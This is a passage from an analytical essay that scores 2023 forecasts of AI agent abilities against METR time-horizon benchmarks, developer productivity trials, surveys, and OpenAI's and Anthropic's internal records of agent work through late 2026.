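It may also explain why a developer new to the code might gain more. Suppose a newcomer needs five times as long to do the task and to repair the agent's work, but the same 15 minutes to prompt and review. Discarding failures would save the newcomer 84 of 390 minutes, or 21 percent, compared with 6 percent for the maintainer. The newcomer's advantage would shrink if reviewing the code also took longer, as it probably would.

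Better agents could change the result quickly. Trying the agent and discarding failures saves p(T − r) − c, which is about 5 minutes at a 38 percent pass rate. Doubling the pass rate to 76 percent, with the other values unchanged, would multiply the saving by five, to about 25 minutes, because the overhead c stays the same. So it is risky to assume that a slowdown measured in early 2025 still holds for later agents.

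### The follow-up: faster, but by an unknown amount

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported its raw results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the original trial and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects than those in the original trial. METR again assigned tasks at random, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

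| Developers | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both follow-up estimates are consistent with no speedup. Their average, with more weight on the more precise one, is about 6 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 16 percent less to 5 percent more. A critic could fairly say the second trial did not establish a speedup.

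Comparing the original estimate with the one for the returning developers gives better evidence that AI had become more useful to them than either follow-up interval does by itself. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it under the original estimate and 82 under the later one, a fall of 31 percent. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of roughly 5 to 50 percent for the fall. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they worked on different tasks for less pay.

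The change in developers' speed was also small compared with the growth in time horizons. The horizon rose about sixfold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.2, while the returning developers went from a moderate slowdown to a moderate speedup. There is no reason to expect speed to grow in proportion to the horizon. The developers still had to choose tasks, explain them and check the results, and AI may have saved little time on these steps.

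METR (2026) calls the new results an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. The main reason is that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. The trial therefore lost many of those who expected AI to help them most. If they were even partly right, their absence makes the measured speedup too small.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding such tasks also biases the measured speedup downwards.

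A single such task can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces total working time by 47 percent, but it appears to save nothing if the tenth task is left out. Even with all ten tasks included, METR's regression would give a reduction of only 21 percent, because it averages proportional changes and weights every task equally, regardless of length. So a trial that included every task could still report a much smaller percentage saving than the reduction in the developer's total hours.

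Nobody knows how much the missing tasks would have changed METR's result. If they made up 30 percent of all tasks and AI halved the time they took, the combined estimate of 6 percent less time would become about 22 percent less. METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for forecasting what agents can do when skilled people use them.

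The lower pay probably added to both kinds of selection, which would also make the speedup look smaller, but METR thinks the main cause of the selection was higher expectations of AI. Some developers submitted tasks but didn't complete them after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If people mostly abandoned tasks that would have been slow by hand, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look too fast and again understate the speedup.

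Working with several agents at once causes a different problem, because it is unclear how much time to record for each task. A developer may start an agent on one task and turn to an unrelated one while it runs. If the agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking its work, the time for that task could reasonably be recorded as either 15 or 40 minutes. Recording 40 would understate the speedup because the developer was also doing other work, while recording 15 could overstate it if switching between tasks slowed that other work. METR says its time measurements for developers who work this way are unreliable.

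Some developers also chose different tasks because they had agents. If they submitted more tasks that AI does well, the measured speedup would be larger than on their usual work, which would partly offset the other biases. The time saved may also be worth less than it seems if nobody would otherwise have done those tasks. Other developers reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. The time saving would understate the benefit of AI if they wrote more tests or better documentation with it, and overstate the benefit if they wrote poorer code.

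METR thinks that most of the bias makes the measured speedup too small and that the raw result is probably a lower bound. Partly because of what participants told it, METR also believes developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is reasonable, but the size of the speedup remains uncertain. The original trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed, so their refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they value it but weaker evidence of how much time it saves them.

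### Why a better trial is difficult

METR's possible remedies all involve trade-offs. It could pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive trials, which might persuade keen AI users to work without their tools for a few days. It could also give everyone a fixed set of tasks, so that nobody could withhold the ones best suited to AI. But METR would then lose the main advantage of its original design, that developers worked on real issues they chose themselves.

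Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part if they faced weeks without AI. The trial would also need more people, because developers differ greatly in speed and METR could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would leave out the time other people spend on the code. METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviews, but not the reviewers' own time. That omission may matter more as agents produce more code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found signs of a bottleneck in code review at companies that adopted agents.

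### A later trial with junior engineers

A randomized trial published by Anthropic researchers in early 2026 measured both speed and learning. According to Clawdbytes (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers worked with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and others with only search and documentation. The groups' completion times did not differ significantly, but the engineers with AI scored 17 percent lower on a test of how well they understood the code.

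The lack of a clear speedup is somewhat surprising, because these engineers were inexperienced and the library was unfamiliar, conditions in which earlier trials suggested AI should help. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially in a trial of only 52 people. The engineers were also trying to learn the library, so the result may not apply to somebody who only wants a working program. If the lower test score reflects a lasting gap in understanding, later work could be slower, and a trial that times only the initial task wouldn't measure that.

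Researchers have not agreed on a common measure, which makes these trials harder to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, though a typical study used only about five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple claim that covers all settings. A forecast that AI will make programmers "twice as productive" therefore needs to specify the programmers, the measure, and the date.

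## What do records of agents at work inside companies show?

Companies can study the effect of agents without asking anyone to stop using AI, because they already have records of the tasks their employees give to agents. If a company also estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, it can calculate how often agents succeed at tasks of each length. This is the closest field evidence to a benchmark time horizon. OpenAI and Google both published such figures in autumn 2026, and agents did much worse than one would expect from benchmarks.

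### How OpenAI scored its researchers' tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses data from January to July on sessions in which members of the research organisation gave work to coding agents. The data cover most but not all such use, and "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Employees chose what to delegate, so the sample represents the work they thought worth giving to an agent, which may be quite different from research work as a whole.

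An AI system judged whether each task succeeded. The task lengths are estimates of how long a human would take, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. The uncertain tasks probably include many messy ones, since those are the hardest to check.

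The September success rates include tasks on which a person helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
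|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company means an AI that handles clearly specified research work under human direction, including some jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails about two-thirds of the time on tasks of four to eight hours could still qualify, because the definition allows human direction and, like the old forecasts, doesn't specify a success rate.

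Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved code for running finished models and serving them to users. The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments to train and test models. These differences give some support to Byrnes's early objection to Ngo that what a person does in a given length of time matters a great deal.

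The AI judge may also have missed some failures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. If the judge accepted such work, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

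A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers could delegate different work in October than in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned this may explain part of the improvement.

As agents improve, researchers may give them harder problems of the same length, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. Researchers may also delegate more of the work that agents do well, which would raise the success rate and exaggerate the progress. OpenAI's September post contains some evidence of this second effect. Between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest known success rates.

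An invented example shows how large the effect of a change in the mix of tasks could be. Suppose a quarter of delegated tasks are monitoring, with a success rate of 79 percent, and the rest are code for serving models, with a rate of 25 percent. The overall rate is 38.5 percent. If monitoring grows to half of all tasks, the overall rate rises 13.5 points to 52 percent, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. By comparison, OpenAI recorded a rise of 23 points for tasks of two to four hours.

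OpenAI could remove this effect by keeping the mix of tasks constant. If w_k is the share of tasks of kind k in March and s_k(t) is the success rate on that kind in month t, the adjusted rate is

S(t) = Σ w_k · s_k(t).

This rate rises only when agents get better at particular kinds of work. It would still not reflect a change within one kind of work, such as researchers asking for harder monitoring than before.

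### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used the company records to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He found an 80 percent horizon of nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In November 2026 he calculated that the benchmark-based estimates, about six and nine hours, were 41 and 33 times as long.

Those longer figures are estimates. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, using a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double a model's 80 percent horizon. A five-point error would therefore change his ratios by a factor of two, which would still leave agents at OpenAI with a horizon about one-sixteenth as long as the benchmarks suggest.

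Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. This argument relies only on OpenAI's data, since Google's chart covers only one period.

METR's formula makes it possible to check how far Naam's argument depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's two rates for each month are enough to determine a curve, if we treat all tasks of two to four hours as taking 2.8 hours and all those of four to eight hours as taking 5.7 (the geometric means of each range's endpoints). Those lengths are one doubling apart, so for October

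b = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46.

The same calculation for March gives a b of 0.69, and the two curves give the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80 percent horizon for October matches Naam's adjusted figure, though the methods differ and the match may be a coincidence. The 50 percent horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon would take 19 months to double at the rate it grew.

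Epoch AI's index rose 14 points a year, which by Naam's rule means a doubling every 4.3 months, or a 3.1-fold increase from March to October. At that rate, the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's records would have widened by about a fifth at 50 percent success but more than doubled at 80 percent. Naam may well be right that highly reliable work is improving slowly, but that doesn't mean all real work is improving slowly.

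The gap also looks smaller at 50 percent. If the working week that Faisal reported from METR's November update is a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, it is 18 times as long as the value from OpenAI's records. Even if horizons double every four months, they would still take more than a year to grow that much.

These curves are sensitive to small changes in the data, particularly at 80 percent, where they extend well below the two-hour tasks used to fit them. If the October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The 50 percent horizon would have changed by only about seven minutes. A change in the mix of tasks could easily move the success rate by three points.

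### How much of the gap could disappear?

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for errors in agents' tools and for researchers giving agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Such tasks reduce the 80 percent horizon far more than the 50 percent one. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 80 percent of the others has a recorded success rate of 72 percent. On the October curve above, agents reach 72 percent at 32 minutes, so removing the impossible tasks would double the 80 percent horizon to that length.

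| Share of tasks that nobody could do | 50 percent horizon on the rest | 80 percent horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 32 minutes |
| 20% | 4 h 6 min | 56 minutes |

Using the last row would remove much of Naam's gap, but his benchmark-based estimate of about nine hours would still be more than nine times as long. Whether to remove these tasks depends on the forecast. A good employee asks what an ambiguous request means, so an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job. Removing impossible tasks is fairer, as long as the agent says they are impossible and doesn't hand in something useless.

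More of the gap may come from METR basing its horizons on how long newcomers take to do the tasks. Naam mentions that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer, and points out that his gaps are much larger than that. But dividing his ratios by ten leaves gaps of only about 3 times at OpenAI and 4 times at Google. Dividing them instead by 5 to 18, the range METR measured between newcomers and maintainers, leaves gaps of about 2 to 8 times.

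If time horizons double every four months, ratios of 33 and 41 would mean that real work trails benchmarks by 20 to 21 months. The correction for human times would reduce that delay to between three and a half months and a year. So most of the disagreement could come from the choice of whose working time to count.

That correction assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for experts. OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take, and if it had a capable outsider in mind, dividing by ten would be wrong. OpenAI could settle the question by having some of its own researchers and some skilled outsiders do a random sample of the recorded tasks by hand.

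Naam acknowledges that METR knew about the difference in human times. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had also warned that times on benchmarks and in real work might differ significantly. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. The warning doesn't make up for an error that large if someone uses the scenario to predict when agents will do real research.

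### What METR found inside Anthropic

AI can speed up research even when its time horizon on unaided work is short. In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation at Anthropic that Infobae describes as an 11-week internal review. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

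Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the public report at length on his blog, thezvi. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's uncertainty was wider than that interval, and it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

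METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. Infobae puts AI's share at about 80 percent. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused half of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.45 times the old one, so AI made progress about 31 percent faster. If AI caused 80 percent of it, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI made progress about 61 percent faster.

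This attribution depends partly on interviews and surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported large benefits from AI. METR says these reports are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress but are hard to interpret. The staff knew their own work well, but so did the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

METR had unusually good access, including internal benchmark scores, spending on agents, counts of code changes and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic declined a few requests for sensitive information and could redact anything from METR's report of roughly 100 pages. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR's staff can judge that better than outsiders, but readers can't check the redacted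 evidence and so have reason to give the conclusion less weight.

### Could spending explain the acceleration?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. A laboratory that hires more people, runs more experiments and buys more data should improve its models faster even if its researchers never use an agent.

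METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That rules out the simplest version of the spending explanation, but spending also pays for staff, data and the compute used in experiments. The spending and AI explanations also overlap. Anthropic may spend more on running agents because they are useful, and any resulting progress would come from both AI and spending. To separate them, we would need to know what Anthropic would have achieved with the same money and no agents.

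Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Evidence from other laboratories gives this some support. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured across the industry since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, though the comparison is loose because the two indices use different benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its October model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

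If agents had become good enough to double the pace of research everywhere, we would expect to see it at all three leading laboratories, not only at Anthropic. Anthropic might use agents better or have stronger ones. But catching up and higher spending would also produce a large acceleration at one company, so the comparison should make us more cautious about attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

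METR's finding can still be consistent with OpenAI's records. METR heard that AI accelerated research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. An agent that fails at a four-hour task on its own may still save a researcher two hours if the researcher corrects it halfway through, but the task would count as a failure in OpenAI's October rates. Anthropic's own figures also describe supervised work. The company says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

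The investigation also doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because METR measured progress by benchmark scores. If benchmarks overstate improvement on messy work, Anthropic's index may overstate it too. Anthropic could have doubled how fast its models improve on well-specified tasks while their ability to do a researcher's ordinary work grew much more slowly.

### More code and somewhat more software

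Researchers have measured developers' output outside the AI laboratories. He et al. (2026) studied 802 developers and found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

A release is closer to what users care about than a pull request, and a pull request is closer than a line of code. The measures closer to users are also harder to increase. Splitting up changes can raise the number of pull requests, but a release usually requires someone to decide what goes into it, test the parts together and fix whatever breaks.

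The results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang don't contradict each other, because AI can greatly speed up one part of a job without having much effect on the whole. If writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. A rise of 180 percent means 2.8 times as much coding activity. If we treat that as a speed, so that k = 2.8, an increase of 30 percent in releases is what we would expect if coding made up about 36 percent of the work and everything else took as long as before. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is a rough illustration, since 180 percent is the top of the range and more activity is not the same as more speed. Agents could also start to do the rest of the work.

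OpenAI says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. More experiments would speed up research only if people or agents also chose good ones and understood the results.

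Spending on agents is an even weaker measure of what the agents achieve. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day. This suggests that researchers find agents worth running, at least when their employer pays, but not that each has gained almost six assistants, since several agents may work on versions of the same problem and a researcher may discard most of what they produce.

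### Why three times the speed is not three times the value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

The survey defined value as what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. One question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The third asked what fraction of the value would remain without AI.

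Speed and value differ mainly because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project, so she wouldn't have built it without AI.

Suppose she has a 40-hour week and her main analysis would fill it without AI. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours. She spends the other 10 on dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand and are worth half as much as the analysis.

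| What she compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks she did with AI | (40 + 80) / 40 | 3 times |
| Speed on the tasks she would have done anyway | 40 / 30 | 1.3 times |
| Value of the week's work | (1 + 0.5) / 1 | 1.5 times |

All three answers are correct, and the researcher is spending her time sensibly. But a manager who expected three times as many findings would be disappointed. METR suspects that people asked about productivity often think of the tasks they now do with AI, which gives the largest number.

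The value of someone's work can grow more than their speed does. AI may let them do important work they couldn't do before, and a question about time saved would miss much of that benefit. But additional output can be worth less per unit, since a tenth dashboard probably helps less than the first.

In a more concrete survey question, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If a team of ten would be equally happy with six people and agents, each of the six must be producing about 1.7 times as much value as before. That is within the range of METR's value answers, but the choice was hypothetical. A smaller team also has more computing power per person, which could have made respondents more willing to give up colleagues. In a separate question,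 respondents would have given up 30 percent of their team's computing power.

METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of an employee's work. Also, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay.

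The survey has a serious sampling problem as well. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own network, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. People who use AI heavily may have been more willing to spend time on a long survey about it, and they reported larger gains. METR removed ten badly inconsistent responses and found that most of its main results did not depend on where it set the cutoff for inconsistency, though the median speed did.

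METR looked closely at the seven people who had reported ten times the value or more in at least two answers. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in speed or quantity than in value.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, their speedup would be about 2 times instead of 3, and the change in value would be between a 6 percent loss and a 34 percent gain. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to better tools, different people and questions about value. METR's own employees, who know the trial well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly believes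 that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate, but they may also have given its result too much weight.

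## How does the same forecast come out under each yardstick?

A scorer has to give each 2023 forecast a task length to test it against all this evidence. Ngo supplied ten minutes for office work on a computer. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* lists developing new apps among one-day tasks, so eight hours is a reasonable bar for his prediction about apps. A plan over multiple days needs at least two working days, or 16 hours. Kokotajlo's column has 2,000 seconds for 2026. The researchers' survey gave no length for the payment site, so the scorer has to assume it takes one working day, the length Ngo gave for apps.

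Time horizon estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so the date when agents reach a given horizon is uncertain by one doubling time, or three to seven months, either way. A forecast that misses by less than about a year therefore counts as "about right".

Dates marked "est." extend a measured trend. The last column uses OpenAI's records at a 50 percent success rate.

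| Forecast and bar | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Human-reviewed work | Other computer work | Field records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: any ten-minute computer task by end of 2025 | Mid to late 2024: too late | Early 2025: about right | Cannot be told | Early 2026 to mid-2027 (est.): about right or too early | By March 2026: about right |
| A: whole apps by end of 2025 (8 hours) | February 2026: about right | Autumn 2026 to early 2027 (est.): about a year too early | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Not yet: too early |
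| B: people still better at multi-day plans at end of 2025 (16 hours) | Spring 2026: about right | Not yet: about right | Not by end of 2025: about right | Not yet: about right | Not yet: about right |
| C: nearly all 2,000-second tasks in 2026 | December 2024: too late | By November 2025: about right | Cannot be told | Autumn 2026 to mid-2028 (est.): about right or too early | By March 2026: about right |
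| D: payment site by 2028 (8 hours) | February 2026: too late | Autumn 2026 to early 2027 (est.): too late | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Not yet, mid-2027 (est.): about right |

Human review provides almost no dates, because METR's maintainers judged only small code changes, written by models no newer than late 2025. Forecast B can still be scored under human review, because agents had not reached 16 hours by the end of 2025 even on automatic tests, and stricter judging can only make them reach that mark later.

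Ngo's forecast about apps and the researchers' forecast about a payment site both involve tasks that take one eight-hour working day, but their dates are more than two years apart. METR's 50 percent horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, two months after Ngo's deadline and about two years before the researchers' date. OpenAI's 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around July 2027, a year and a half after Ngo's deadline and within about a year of the researchers' date.

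The midpoint between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2028 is roughly the end of March 2027. Ngo looks like the better forecaster under any yardstick by which the crossing comes before then, and the surveyed researchers do if it comes later.

### Ten-minute computer tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, a 50 percent horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, depending on the task suite and the software that ran it. By December, o1 had reached 40 minutes. Agents therefore passed ten minutes on software tasks at least a year before Ngo's deadline. But Ngo expected most of his items to come true in spring 2025, and measured against that date, his forecast was off by less than a year.

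The result is the same whether the ten minutes are an experienced employee's or a newcomer's. A job that takes an experienced employee ten minutes may take a newcomer 50 minutes to three hours, and METR's scale would count it as that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025, and GPT-5 reached about three hours that August. At 80 percent success, the deadline falls between the dates when models reached roughly the low and high ends of that range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49 minutes in November 2025, but no model reached three hours until Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

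Ngo also wrote "any" task. On their fitted curves, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would complete about 93 and 95 percent of ten-minute software tasks. At those rates, an agent given 48 of them, a full day's worth, would fail two or three. METR's fitting method tends to underrate models on easy tasks, so the true rates may be higher, but a strict scorer would still mark the forecast wrong if there were even one kind of task that agents couldn't do.

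"Beat any human" implies a contest between an agent and a person, which METR doesn't run. METR uses its testers' times to set the length of each task, and the agent only has to pass. Suppose a person succeeds on 90 percent of ten-minute tasks and an agent on 80 percent, independently of each other. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so if speed breaks ties, the agent wins 80 percent of the contests and the person wins 18 percent. If two correct results count as a draw, the agent wins 8 percent and the person wins 18 percent.

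Office work also involves programs made for people to look at and click on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used existing benchmark scores to estimate that the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizon for software work. In March 2025 the software horizon was about an hour, so the horizon for operating a computer by sight was roughly 36 to 90 seconds. It had to double between 2.7 and 4.1 times to reach ten minutes. It would get there between February and July 2026 if it doubled every four months, or between late 2026 and summer 2027 if it doubled every seven. Forecast A would then be too early by between two months and more than a year and a half.

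Those dates are based on little data. OSWorld was METR's only benchmark of computer use from images, and METR didn't have separate success rates for its easier and harder tasks, so it had to assume that success falls as steeply with task length on OSWorld as on software tasks.

Progress may also have been sudden. The OSWorld paper attributes 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If better clicking fixed all of those failures, an agent that failed 70 percent of its tasks would fail only 17.5 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those attempts would go wrong later. Agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text, so poor clicking probably isn't the whole explanation. But a large improvement in clicking could have brought agents to a ten-minute time horizon earlier than the estimate, perhaps even before Ngo's deadline.

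Newer results could move this date more than any other in the table.

### Multi-day plans

On this yardstick, forecast B was right at the end of 2025, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about six hours, well short of two working days. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and the forecast no longer held by that spring, when Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week by November. Ngo separately guessed that coherence over multiple days was six to seven years away, which now looks about three years too late, although the fast end of his range began around 2026.

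Even this verdict depends on what counts as a day. Ngo's rule of thumb used 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. Two such days are about five and a half hours, a horizon GPT-5.2 passed in December 2025. By this conversion, agents reached a multi-day horizon a few weeks before Ngo's deadline, at least at a 50 percent success rate. The word "robustly" still favours Forecast B, because at 80 percent success the best horizon was about an hour at the end of 2025 and about three hours in spring 2026.

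The benchmark evidence is also sparse where multi-day work begins. The suite METR used until autumn 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks, but a long task with a fixed goal still differs from work whose plan has to change along the way.

OpenAI's records suggest much shorter task lengths. In October 2026, agents succeeded on their own at only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company's "research intern" takes on longer jobs under human direction, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company still rarely used agents for high-level planning. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. Agents there can do days' worth of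 work while people decide what the work should be, but forecast B was about pursuing the plan as well as doing the work.

### Kokotajlo's curve

Kokotajlo expected agents to be able to carry out the multi-day plans in forecast B by the end of 2027. The 80 percent horizon should reach 16 hours between early 2027 and that autumn, so his date looks about right by that measure. Measured by the 50 percent horizon, his date was more than a year and a half too late.

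Kokotajlo's figure of 2,000 seconds for 2026 is harder to score because it covers nearly all intellectual tasks, so it depends on the kind of work that agents do worst. If that is operating a computer by sight, and its horizon is still as far behind the software horizon as it was in 2025, a 33-minute horizon there requires a software horizon of 22 hours if the gap is 40 times, or 56 hours if it is 100 times. The software horizon reported in November 2026, a working week, lies between the two. The software column in the table, where his forecast looks too late, therefore tests a much easier claim than the one he made.

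His column lists "singularity" for 2027, which nobody can score yet. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds, in *Quickly, There's No Time* on his blog thezvi, that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive that year. Both are new forecasts, not evidence that the old one came true.

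### One payment site, or a dependable builder of them

The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could implement it within a year, so one convincing demonstration should be enough. On METR's curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26 percent of eight-hour tasks in August 2025. By then, a laboratory that could choose a suitable site and spend months preparing the agent could very likely have produced such a demonstration. On this reading, the forecast of 2028 was more than two years too late.

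A business that wants an agent to build such sites unaided needs a higher success rate. The next table extends the curve for Mythos Preview to several success rates and shows how many doublings are needed to reach eight hours at each.

| Success rate required | Horizon in spring 2026 | Eight hours, doubling every 4 months | Eight hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours or more | Already passed | Already passed |
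| 80% | 3 h 6 min | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 95% | 27 minutes | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The researchers' date is too late if the required success rate is 80 percent, about right at 95 percent, and about right or too early at 99 percent. The dates in the last two rows are rough because METR has little evidence about high success rates. But changing only the required rate can make the same forecast too early instead of too late.

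The assumed task length matters less. If the site would take a developer a week instead of a day, the dates for 80 percent and above are 9 to 16 months later. Security could matter more, because an expert reviewer would reject some insecure sites that count as successes in the table.

The same question applies to the survey's other agent task, fine-tuning an open model. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks that involved launching training runs. Those runs may be harder than the one in the survey, but at a similar success rate, agents could easily produce a demonstration and would still be some way from doing the task dependably.

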